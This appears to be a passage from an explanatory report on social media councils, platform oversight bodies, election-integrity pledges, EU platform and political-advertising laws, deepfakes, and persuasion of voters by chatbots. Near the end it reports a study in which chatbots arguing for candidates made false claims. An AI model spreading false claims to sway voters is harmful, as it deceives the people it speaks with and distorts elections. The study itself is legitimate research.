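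The Global Digital Policy Incubator's *Social Media Councils* outlines ARTICLE 19's plan, which was the starting point for discussion. Each country would have a council to hear appeals against platforms' decisions. All the councils would apply one global code based on human rights law, and a global association would link them. Participants broadly agreed that human rights standards should govern moderation but could not agree on where a council should sit.

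GDPi wanted a single global council. ARTICLE 19's *Social Media Councils* (2021) preferred national ones, except where a government or another powerful interest was likely to capture them. A global council could apply the same standards everywhere, and companies would find it easier to join one body than dozens. Members of national councils would understand the language and politics behind a post, and each council would have fewer cases. Regional councils were a compromise for places where civil society is weak or under surveillance.

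The other dispute was over what a council should do. An advisory council would tell platforms whether their rules respected human rights, but would not consider individual posts. A council that decided cases could help people whose posts had been removed, but might receive more complaints than it could handle. ARTICLE 19 described the main camps as supporters of a global advisory body and supporters of national bodies that decide cases. In *Platform-Proofing Democracy* (2021), the legal scholars Kettemann and Fertmann read the proposals of both GDPi and ARTICLE 19 as combining the two functions, so the organisations may have been closer on this than on geography. Some companies also liked the idea of a council that would review governments' removal requests, but ARTICLE 19 objected that only an independent court should do that.

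ARTICLE 19's consultation paper describes how such a body might run. Its example governing board has 23 members, only three from social media companies, and meets two days a month. The council could order an apology, a right of reply or the return of a deleted post, but not a fine, and platforms would comply because they had promised to. One suggestion was to leave a disputed post up and undemoted while the council considered it, unless the likely harm was too serious to put right later. The false polling date would fall under that exception, because people who missed the election could not vote afterward. But a board that meets two days a month would probably not see the case until after the election.

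In a project with more than 30 researchers, HIIG (2023) found that larger councils may have more legitimacy but decide less effectively. The digital rights group EFF had a more basic worry, that councils would either lend respectability to a broken system or turn into "a kind of global speech police". It sided with ARTICLE 19 on national councils, and it wanted councils to advise platforms and check whether each one followed its own rules. This role would limit a council's power to do harm, but a platform with bad rules could pass the check by applying them faithfully.

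### The Oversight Board and Europe's dispute bodies

Councils won endorsements but few members. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's Transatlantic Working Group supported them, but its support was not independent because the group included both Donahoe and ARTICLE 19's director of law and policy. ARTICLE 19 discussed a pilot in Ireland from March 2020 to July 2021, and the discussions led to a recommendation to form a working group. In 2023 HIIG observed that most platforms had avoided setting up a council of any kind.

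The main exception is Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020. It is global, as GDPi wanted, and it decides cases, as ARTICLE 19 wanted, but it covers only Meta's services. Meta funded it through a trust, initially with $130 million. The company must follow the Board's rulings on particular posts but not its recommendations about general rules.

The EU's Digital Services Act created another kind of reviewer, private dispute bodies certified by national regulators. Users can go to them when a platform removes or demotes a post or rejects a complaint about one. Members of the European Parliament had also proposed an advisory European Social Media Council, but the final law does not include it.

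| | ARTICLE 19's proposed council | Oversight Board | EU dispute bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | One country | Worldwide | European Union |
| Platforms | Any that join | Meta's only | All but the smallest |
| Individual cases | Platforms promise to comply | Binding on Meta | Not binding |
| General rules | Gives guidance | Gives non-binding advice | No role |
| Funding | Partly from platforms | Trust funded by Meta | Mostly fees from platforms |

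In 2023 the Oversight Board received almost 400,000 appeals and issued just over 50 decisions, about one for every 8,000. The European bodies handle more cases. According to the European Commission, they reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. This suggests that outside review finds mistakes that the companies' own procedures miss. The 52 per cent figure can't be applied to all platform decisions, because the people who appeal are those with the strongest grievances.

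Kettemann and Fertmann think a council's main value is in using a few leading cases to improve the whole system. Their example is a breast cancer awareness post that Instagram removed for nudity in October 2020. The Board ruled on it in January 2021, long after the campaign ended, and stressed that its decisions therefore had to affect more than the single case. But complaints will not expose hidden demotion. Kettemann and Fertmann also warn that a company may use a council as a fig leaf.

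Meta's reversal in 2025 tested the Board's influence. In April the Board criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily and without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights. Meta did not need the Board's permission for the changes, and it ended fact-checking in the United States that month.

### Democratic governments acting together

Only a government can compel an unwilling platform to act. From late 2020, Donahoe wrote increasingly about what democracies should do together. GDPi's list of her work includes *A Rights-Respecting Digital Policy Agenda for the New Administration* and *System Rivalry: How Democracies Must Compete with Digital Authoritarians*. In 2021 she led a working group for *Reversing the Tide*, a report on US strategy against authoritarianism from a task force that Freedom House convened with the Center for Strategic and International Studies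 and the McCain Institute. Her article *The Digital Technology Agenda at the Summit for Democracy* appeared the same year, before President Biden hosted the first summit in December.

These titles present technology policy as a contest with authoritarian states, with platforms as one of several subjects. In her 2020 essays, she had urged governments to leave platforms' immunity from liability unchanged and to require platforms to be open about their rules and ranking.

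The summit produced little of that kind. The Biden administration announced up to $424 million for causes such as supporting independent media and fighting corruption, and joined Australia, Denmark and Norway in an effort to restrict exports of surveillance technology. In April 2022 the United States and about 60 partners issued the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, which is not legally binding and mostly concerns governments' own conduct. Congress did not pass a general law on platform transparency.

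The European Union came closer to what Donahoe had asked for. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year whether their services, including their ranking algorithms, endanger elections or public debate. They must reduce the risks they find, pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. None of those findings concerned what users may say. But "risks to public debate" is vague, and a cautious company could reduce those risks by demoting lawful posts that officials dislike.

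### The charge of informal censorship

Critics in the United States argue that this had already happened there without any law. The First Amendment stops officials from banning a lawful post, but they can ask a platform to remove it, and a company that fears regulation has good reason to agree. University researchers may help by finding the posts. Because the company makes the final decision, the person who posted it has no obvious way to challenge the removal in court and may never learn that an official was involved. The strongest form of the objection is that the state gets the result of censorship without having to justify it, whether or not the post was true.

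Some evidence supports this view. Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals sued the Biden administration, and in July 2023 a federal judge found they would probably win. His order restricted officials' contacts with platforms and with the Stanford Internet Observatory. An appeals court narrowed the order and dropped the part about the Observatory, but agreed that several agencies had probably coerced or unduly influenced platforms. In August 2024 Zuckerberg wrote to Congress that senior officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove posts about Covid-19, including humour and satire, and that the pressure was wrong.

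The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court 6–3 in *Murthy v. Missouri* (June 2024). Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the plaintiffs had not shown a sufficient link between officials' requests and the restrictions on their own posts, since platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had often begun doing so before officials contacted them. The Court did not decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment.

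The record of the Observatory's Election Integrity Partnership gives defenders of the researchers a better argument. By the partnership's own count, platforms removed, labelled or otherwise restricted about 35 per cent of the links it flagged. Since the platforms ignored most of the university's reports, they were not taking orders from it. Refusing a regulator is harder, however, and the figure does not cover requests that officials made in private.

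Since January 2025 the critics' view has been US policy. On his first day back in office Trump signed an order forbidding federal officials to abridge lawful speech, and in April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. In December it barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner closely associated with the Digital Services Act. Donahoe could accept the principle behind the order, since she too had told officials not to threaten platforms over their moderation. The visa bans are harder to reconcile with that principle because they punish people largely for advocacy and lawmaking.

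The lawsuit and the congressional investigations targeted the Observatory, not GDPi. *Stanford's Cyber Policy Center Coordinates International Internet Censorship*, a later article in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, attacks GDPi's former host. It describes a dinner with foreign officials and a plan for closer networks of regulators, academics and technology experts, with one summary for the participants and a modified one for the public. Critics can fairly object to the private summary, but the plan as quoted does not mention removing posts.

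GDPi is still open to the critics' argument because its work is to bring officials, companies and academics together. The Transatlantic Working Group hoped councils would help companies share information and spot "bad actors" early, which is close to what the critics fear. ARTICLE 19's proposal contains a partial safeguard. Governments could attend a council only as observers, and the council would publish its decisions, so a user who lost an appeal could at least find out who had decided it and why.

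## What protects elections from digital manipulation

Two international commissions began work in 2018 on protecting elections from digital interference. Both had members at Stanford, but neither was a GDPi project. Former NATO secretary general Anders Fogh Rasmussen and former US homeland security secretary Michael Chertoff chaired the Transatlantic Commission on Election Integrity, and Donahoe was a member. She was not a member of the Kofi Annan Commission on Elections and Democracy in the Digital Age, and its report does not list her in the acknowledgements.

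The Kofi Annan Commission had four Stanford members: the political scientist Stephen Stedman, the law professor Nathaniel Persily, Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, and Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia. The commission worked through Stanford's Project on Democracy and the Internet, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *FSI scholars join high-level commission on democracy in the digital age*. A small research team at CDDRL supported Stedman, who was the commission's secretary-general.

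### The Transatlantic Commission and its pledge

The Alliance of Democracies Foundation, a non-profit based in Copenhagen, announced the Transatlantic Commission in May 2018. The commission had 14 members, including Joe Biden and former British deputy prime minister Nick Clegg, according to VOA's *Transatlantic Commission to Focus on Election Meddling*. Rasmussen's consulting firm provided the first funding, and Microsoft added $300,000, according to Roll Call's *Former NATO, DHS Officials Launch Election Interference Commission*.

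The commission's main concern was foreign interference, especially from Russia. Chertoff and Rasmussen set out its approach in an essay for Foreign Affairs, reprinted as Majalla's *The Unhackable Election*. The commission would assess countries' weaknesses before important votes, track bots on social media, and help a data science company develop software for detecting deepfakes, which are synthetic video or audio of real people. The essay reports that bots produced 15 per cent of the Twitter activity promoting far-right candidates before Italy's 2018 election, though this figure does not measure their influence on votes.

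In February 2019 the commission launched its five-clause Pledge for Election Integrity alongside the Munich Security Conference, with an online registry of the parties and candidates who signed. Eleven members, including Donahoe, explained the idea in a letter in The Irish Times, *EU must guard against election meddling*. They asked politicians to restrain themselves because governments have to respect citizens' rights when they fight disinformation, a constraint that foreign meddlers don't face.

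1. Signatories will not fabricate, use or spread falsified, fabricated, doxed or stolen material for disinformation or propaganda. Doxing means publishing someone's private information. The clause covers genuine documents too, such as the Democratic emails that Russian hackers stole in 2016.
2. They will not spread doctored audio, video or images that impersonate other candidates, including deepfakes.
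3. They will disclose any use of bot networks to spread messages, and will not use such networks to attack opponents, either directly or through third parties.
4. They will maintain their cyber-security and train campaign staff to recognise attacks.
5. They will be open about where their campaign money comes from.

The pledge would stop a candidate from spreading the false polling date, but not the man in the neighbourhood group, because he is not a candidate. It also names nobody to investigate a breach and sets no penalty.

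Biden signed the pledge in June 2019, just after President Trump had said he would probably accept damaging information about an opponent from a foreign government. The Washington Examiner's *Biden pushing back more aggressively against Trump with elections pledge* mentions other signatories in Germany, the United Kingdom and Malta. The Carnegie Endowment (2019), a US think tank, suggested that American campaigns sign it as one way to prepare for deepfakes. But Biden had helped to launch the pledge, so his signature does not show that it persuaded anyone. The politicians most willing to sign probably need the pledge least, and there is no good evidence that it changed any signatory's conduct.

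The same difficulty arose in April 2024, when European parties signed a code of conduct for the European Parliament elections. The Brussels Times' *EU strengthens rules on campaigning ahead of 2024 elections* (2024) reports that all the party groups signed, but ANSA (2024), the Italian news agency, reports that the far-right Identity and Democracy party refused.

### What the Kofi Annan Commission found

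Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general, wanted a commission that looked beyond the United States and Europe. He died before it began work, and Laura Chinchilla, a former president of Costa Rica, chaired it. Over twelve months, the Kofi Annan Commission consulted experts and officials in Brazil, Mexico, Kenya, Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and India, and commissioned research papers on Latin America, Africa and Asia. It published its findings in January 2020 as *Protecting Electoral Integrity in the Digital Age*.

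The report defines electoral integrity as running an election professionally, impartially and transparently, in line with democratic principles and international standards. It emphasizes what it calls mutual security, which requires losers to be confident that they can compete again and winners to be confident that they will be allowed to govern. If disinformation convinces people that their opponents will never give up power, they may start to see cheating or violence as justified. By this reasoning, a false polling date that stops a few dozen people from voting may do less harm than a rumour that officials moved the date to keep one party's supporters away.

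The commission concluded that social media intensifies political polarization but does not cause it on a large scale. The countries most at risk already have deep divisions, low trust and partisan media. In the United States, polarization had been rising since the 1970s, and partisan cable television and talk radio fed it before Facebook existed. This timing rules out social media as the origin of the trend, but cannot show how much of the later increase social media caused.

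The commission found the evidence inconclusive on whether algorithms push people towards extremism. One study of YouTube found a slight bias towards more radical videos, while another attributed the growth of such videos to demand. The experiments on Facebook and X feeds have since partly answered this question, but not for YouTube.

The commission also did not accept that democracies were overwhelmed by disinformation. By one estimate, the average American adult saw and remembered a single fake news article before the 2016 election. Estimates also varied by platform. In Brazil's 2018 election, one study found that junk news made up only 1.2 per cent of the Twitter content it examined, but another found that only four of the 50 most-shared images in public WhatsApp groups contained factual information.

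### A pledge as the price of advertising

Ilves belonged to both commissions, as the Berggruen Institute's *The Trans-Atlantic Commission on Election Integrity* and the Kofi Annan Commission's list of members confirm. The report's Recommendation 3 also endorses the Transatlantic Commission's call for pledges, although both summaries of the recommendations misname that body the "Transnational" Commission. The version it endorses differs slightly from the original, mentioning collusion with foreign governments but leaving out bots, cyber-security and campaign finance.

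To help enforce such promises, Recommendation 11 would have platforms sell political advertising only to candidates, parties and groups that had pledged to avoid deceptive practices. Platforms would then use the pledge to decide whether to accept each advertisement. The recommendation does not say whether this must be the Transatlantic Commission's pledge.

Stedman proposed in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Stanford Experts Publish Recommendations to Safeguard Democratic Elections Around the World* that Facebook reject any advertisement that used a deepfake or lied about what an opponent had said. Clegg, who had left politics to join Facebook in 2018, had recently announced that the company would exempt politicians' advertisements from fact-checking.

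Politicians who have promised not to lie have little ground to object when a platform enforces that promise, but the platform still has to decide what counts as a lie. Recommendation 11 would give companies that power over every paid political message, even though the report warns of "significant harms in empowering companies to be the 'arbiters of truth'". The recommendation would work best for deepfakes and stolen documents, where the facts are easiest to establish, and worst for the exaggerations found in most campaign advertising.

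The report's main evidence that pledges work is Nigeria's Abuja Accord. More than 800 people died in violence around the 2011 election. In January 2015, with Annan as witness, the presidential candidates promised not to incite religious or ethnic violence, and a national committee monitored them. The two main contenders renewed the promise two days before the vote. The commission calls this "a clear success", though the accord's effect can't be separated from other changes since 2011 on the basis of one election. The accord also had two advantages over the Transatlantic pledge, since both main rivals signed it and the committee monitored their compliance.

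### Demands on the platforms

Most of the report's other proposals for platforms depend on compulsion or on cooperation among competitors.

- Governments should define political advertising in law and make platforms publish who bought each advertisement, what it cost, whom it targeted and what it looked like. They should also set a minimum audience size and ban digital political advertising for at least 48 hours before a vote.
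- Governments should compel platforms to share privacy-protected data with certified academic institutions.
- Platforms should have people review posts that reach a certain level of virality, and should build early warning systems that flag dangerous posts before then.
- Platforms should form a coalition against threats to elections, as they had done against terrorism and child exploitation.

Human review of viral posts is an attractive compromise between removing falsehoods and leaving them alone, because it concentrates scarce moderators on the posts that can do the most damage. But it would miss the false polling date if the post never spread beyond one neighbourhood group. Deceptive political claims are harder for the coalition to identify than known terrorist videos. Companies can recognise such a video wherever somebody uploads it, but whether a political claim is deceptive often depends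 on who is speaking and when.

Facebook and Twitter helped fund the commission, along with the Austrian Federal Chancellery, the Open Society Foundation, the United Nations Foundation and the investor William H. Draper III. The report states that this mix of funders encouraged "constructive engagement without compromising the independence of the Commission". Its contents are better evidence of independence than that statement, because it accuses the large platforms of letting hate speech go viral, denying evidence that their products abetted violence and running smear campaigns against critics, and it calls on governments to force them to hand over data.

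### The EU's advertising law

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, turned several of these proposals into binding law. Political advertisements must carry a label and a notice that identifies the sponsor. Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only with their explicit consent, and may not build profiles from sensitive data such as political opinions. Sponsors from outside the EU may not advertise in the three months before a vote. The regulation does not include the proposed minimum audience size or 48-hour pause.

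Google and Meta responded by leaving the market. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blamed "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties" and argued that the targeting rules would make advertisements less relevant. Its ban took effect on 6 October, four days before the regulation did. Politicians can still post on Facebook and Instagram, but they cannot pay to reach more people.

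Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) argues that this hurt mainstream parties most. The group, which tracks political advertising, estimates that parties and other political actors spent about €14 million on online advertisements in the three months before Germany's 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75 per cent of political spending on the major platforms, while the Greens spent about ten times as much. When Saxony-Anhalt voted in September 2026, every party spent effectively nothing on online advertisements.

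These figures show which parties lost a campaign tool, but they don't measure the effect on votes. In the 2025 election the AfD won 20.8 per cent of the vote and the Greens 11.6 per cent, even though the Greens spent much more. The AfD's success on a small budget suggests that it depended less on advertising than its rivals did. Without political advertising, more of the campaign depends on unpaid posts, and ranking algorithms determine how far those spread.

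Critics disagree about whose fault the withdrawal was. Who Targets Me blames the EU for adding limits on targeting to what should have been a transparency law, and thinks the platforms would probably have accepted a narrower one. In *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD*, the German journalist Dachwitz (2026) regards the withdrawal as calculated. He would rather politicians worked on making social media more democratic than asked when they can advertise again.

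Some political advertisements also get past the bans. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found Irish politicians still advertising on Meta's platforms, and Who Targets Me counted a few hundred advertisements mentioning German parties, though most reached few people. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes systemic failures by platforms to enforce their political advertising rules during Hungary's April 2026 election. This evasion leaves voters with less transparency than the old system did, because advertisers who get around a ban by not declaring an advertisement political also avoid the political label.

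A pilot version of the EU's public archive of political advertisements opened on 12 October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026). The archive will record sponsors, spending and whether the money came from inside the EU, but participation is voluntary for now, and the two biggest sellers of political advertisements have left the market. In November the Commission invited interested groups to discuss how to make the political advertising regulation clearer and easier to follow, according to the European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026).

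### Researchers' access to data

Before the Kofi Annan Commission recommended requiring platforms to share data with researchers, Persily had tried to get it voluntarily. His project Social Science One negotiated with Facebook to give approved researchers privacy-protected data, but Stedman said that by early 2020 progress had been so slow that they had lost patience. In 2021 Facebook admitted that data it had supplied left out about half of its US users. The large feed experiments of 2020 also needed Meta's cooperation, which the company can refuse next time.

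The Digital Services Act now gives researchers two legal routes to platform data. They can ask the largest platforms for public data, such as posts and their view counts. Since 29 October 2025 they have also been able to apply for internal data through a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure, and the research must concern risks to the EU. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but the regulator decides.

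This is close to what the Kofi Annan Commission asked for, and the EU has begun to enforce it. The European Commission fined X in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers, and two months earlier it had reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok were also making access to public data too burdensome. But the European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) finds that the Act has not yet made clear whether platforms' measures against harmful advertising work. Because the right covers only risks to the EU, it does little for Brazil, India or Kenya, where the Kofi Annan Commission thought the need for data was greatest.

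### The deepfake warning

In *For election hackers, Deepfake technology is a new and even more dangerous tool*, published after the November 2018 US midterm elections, Chertoff and Donahoe predicted that by the 2020 presidential election almost anyone would probably be able to fabricate a video of any person saying anything. They feared that such videos would make conspiracy theories more believable and destroy public trust. They wanted governments and companies to develop software to detect fakes, and everyone working on elections to teach the public how to spot them.

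The technical forecast was right but several years early. When the Kofi Annan Commission reported in January 2020, its main American example was a "shallow fake", a crudely edited video that made the politician Nancy Pelosi seem drunk. By 2025 consumer software could produce a convincing short video from a typed description.

The forecast of electoral chaos has held up less well. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined cases of AI use that WIRED magazine had collected from that year's elections worldwide. Half involved no attempt to deceive, as when a campaign used AI to translate a speech. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US election, but stressed that data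 on its effects was scarce.

Individual fakes can still be serious. In January 2024 an automated call in a cloned version of Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary, a tactic similar to giving voters a false polling date. According to PolitiFact, a New Orleans street magician made the recording. Regulators fined the political consultant who commissioned it $6 million, though a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news broadcast showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63 per cent of the vote, but the video might have mattered in a close contest.

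The 2018 article predicted that deepfakes would come from hostile governments and lone individuals, but established parties use them too. In October 2025 the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released a video with AI-generated footage of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer speaking a sentence that he had given to a reporter for print. A small label disclosed the use of AI.

Warning the public that any video may be fake has also let politicians disown real ones, a harm the article did not anticipate. PolitiFact records that Trump falsely described a montage of his own gaffes as AI-generated, and made the same claim about a crowd at a rally for his opponent, Kamala Harris. Stedman raised a similar worry about media literacy lessons, which can teach people to distrust good and bad sources alike.

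*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, announced at the Munich Security Conference in 2024, lists 27 technology companies that agreed to help detect and counter deceptive AI content. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) concluded that such commitments were no substitute for enforceable rules and outside oversight.

### Persuasion by chatbot

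AI can also influence voters without faking anything. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked more than 2,300 Americans to discuss the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. Participants rated the candidates on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect earlier research had found for campaign advertisements. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points.

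The chatbots relied mostly on facts and evidence, and became much less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use any. Some of their claims were false, and in all three countries the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more false claims. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a real campaign would first have to persuade its opponents' supporters to talk to a chatbot, which is probably harder than showing them an advertisement.

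The 2019 pledge would forbid a campaign from using a chatbot to spread fabricated material. But a chatbot that openly represented a candidate and argued from facts would break none of the pledge's five clauses, even if it persuaded many voters.
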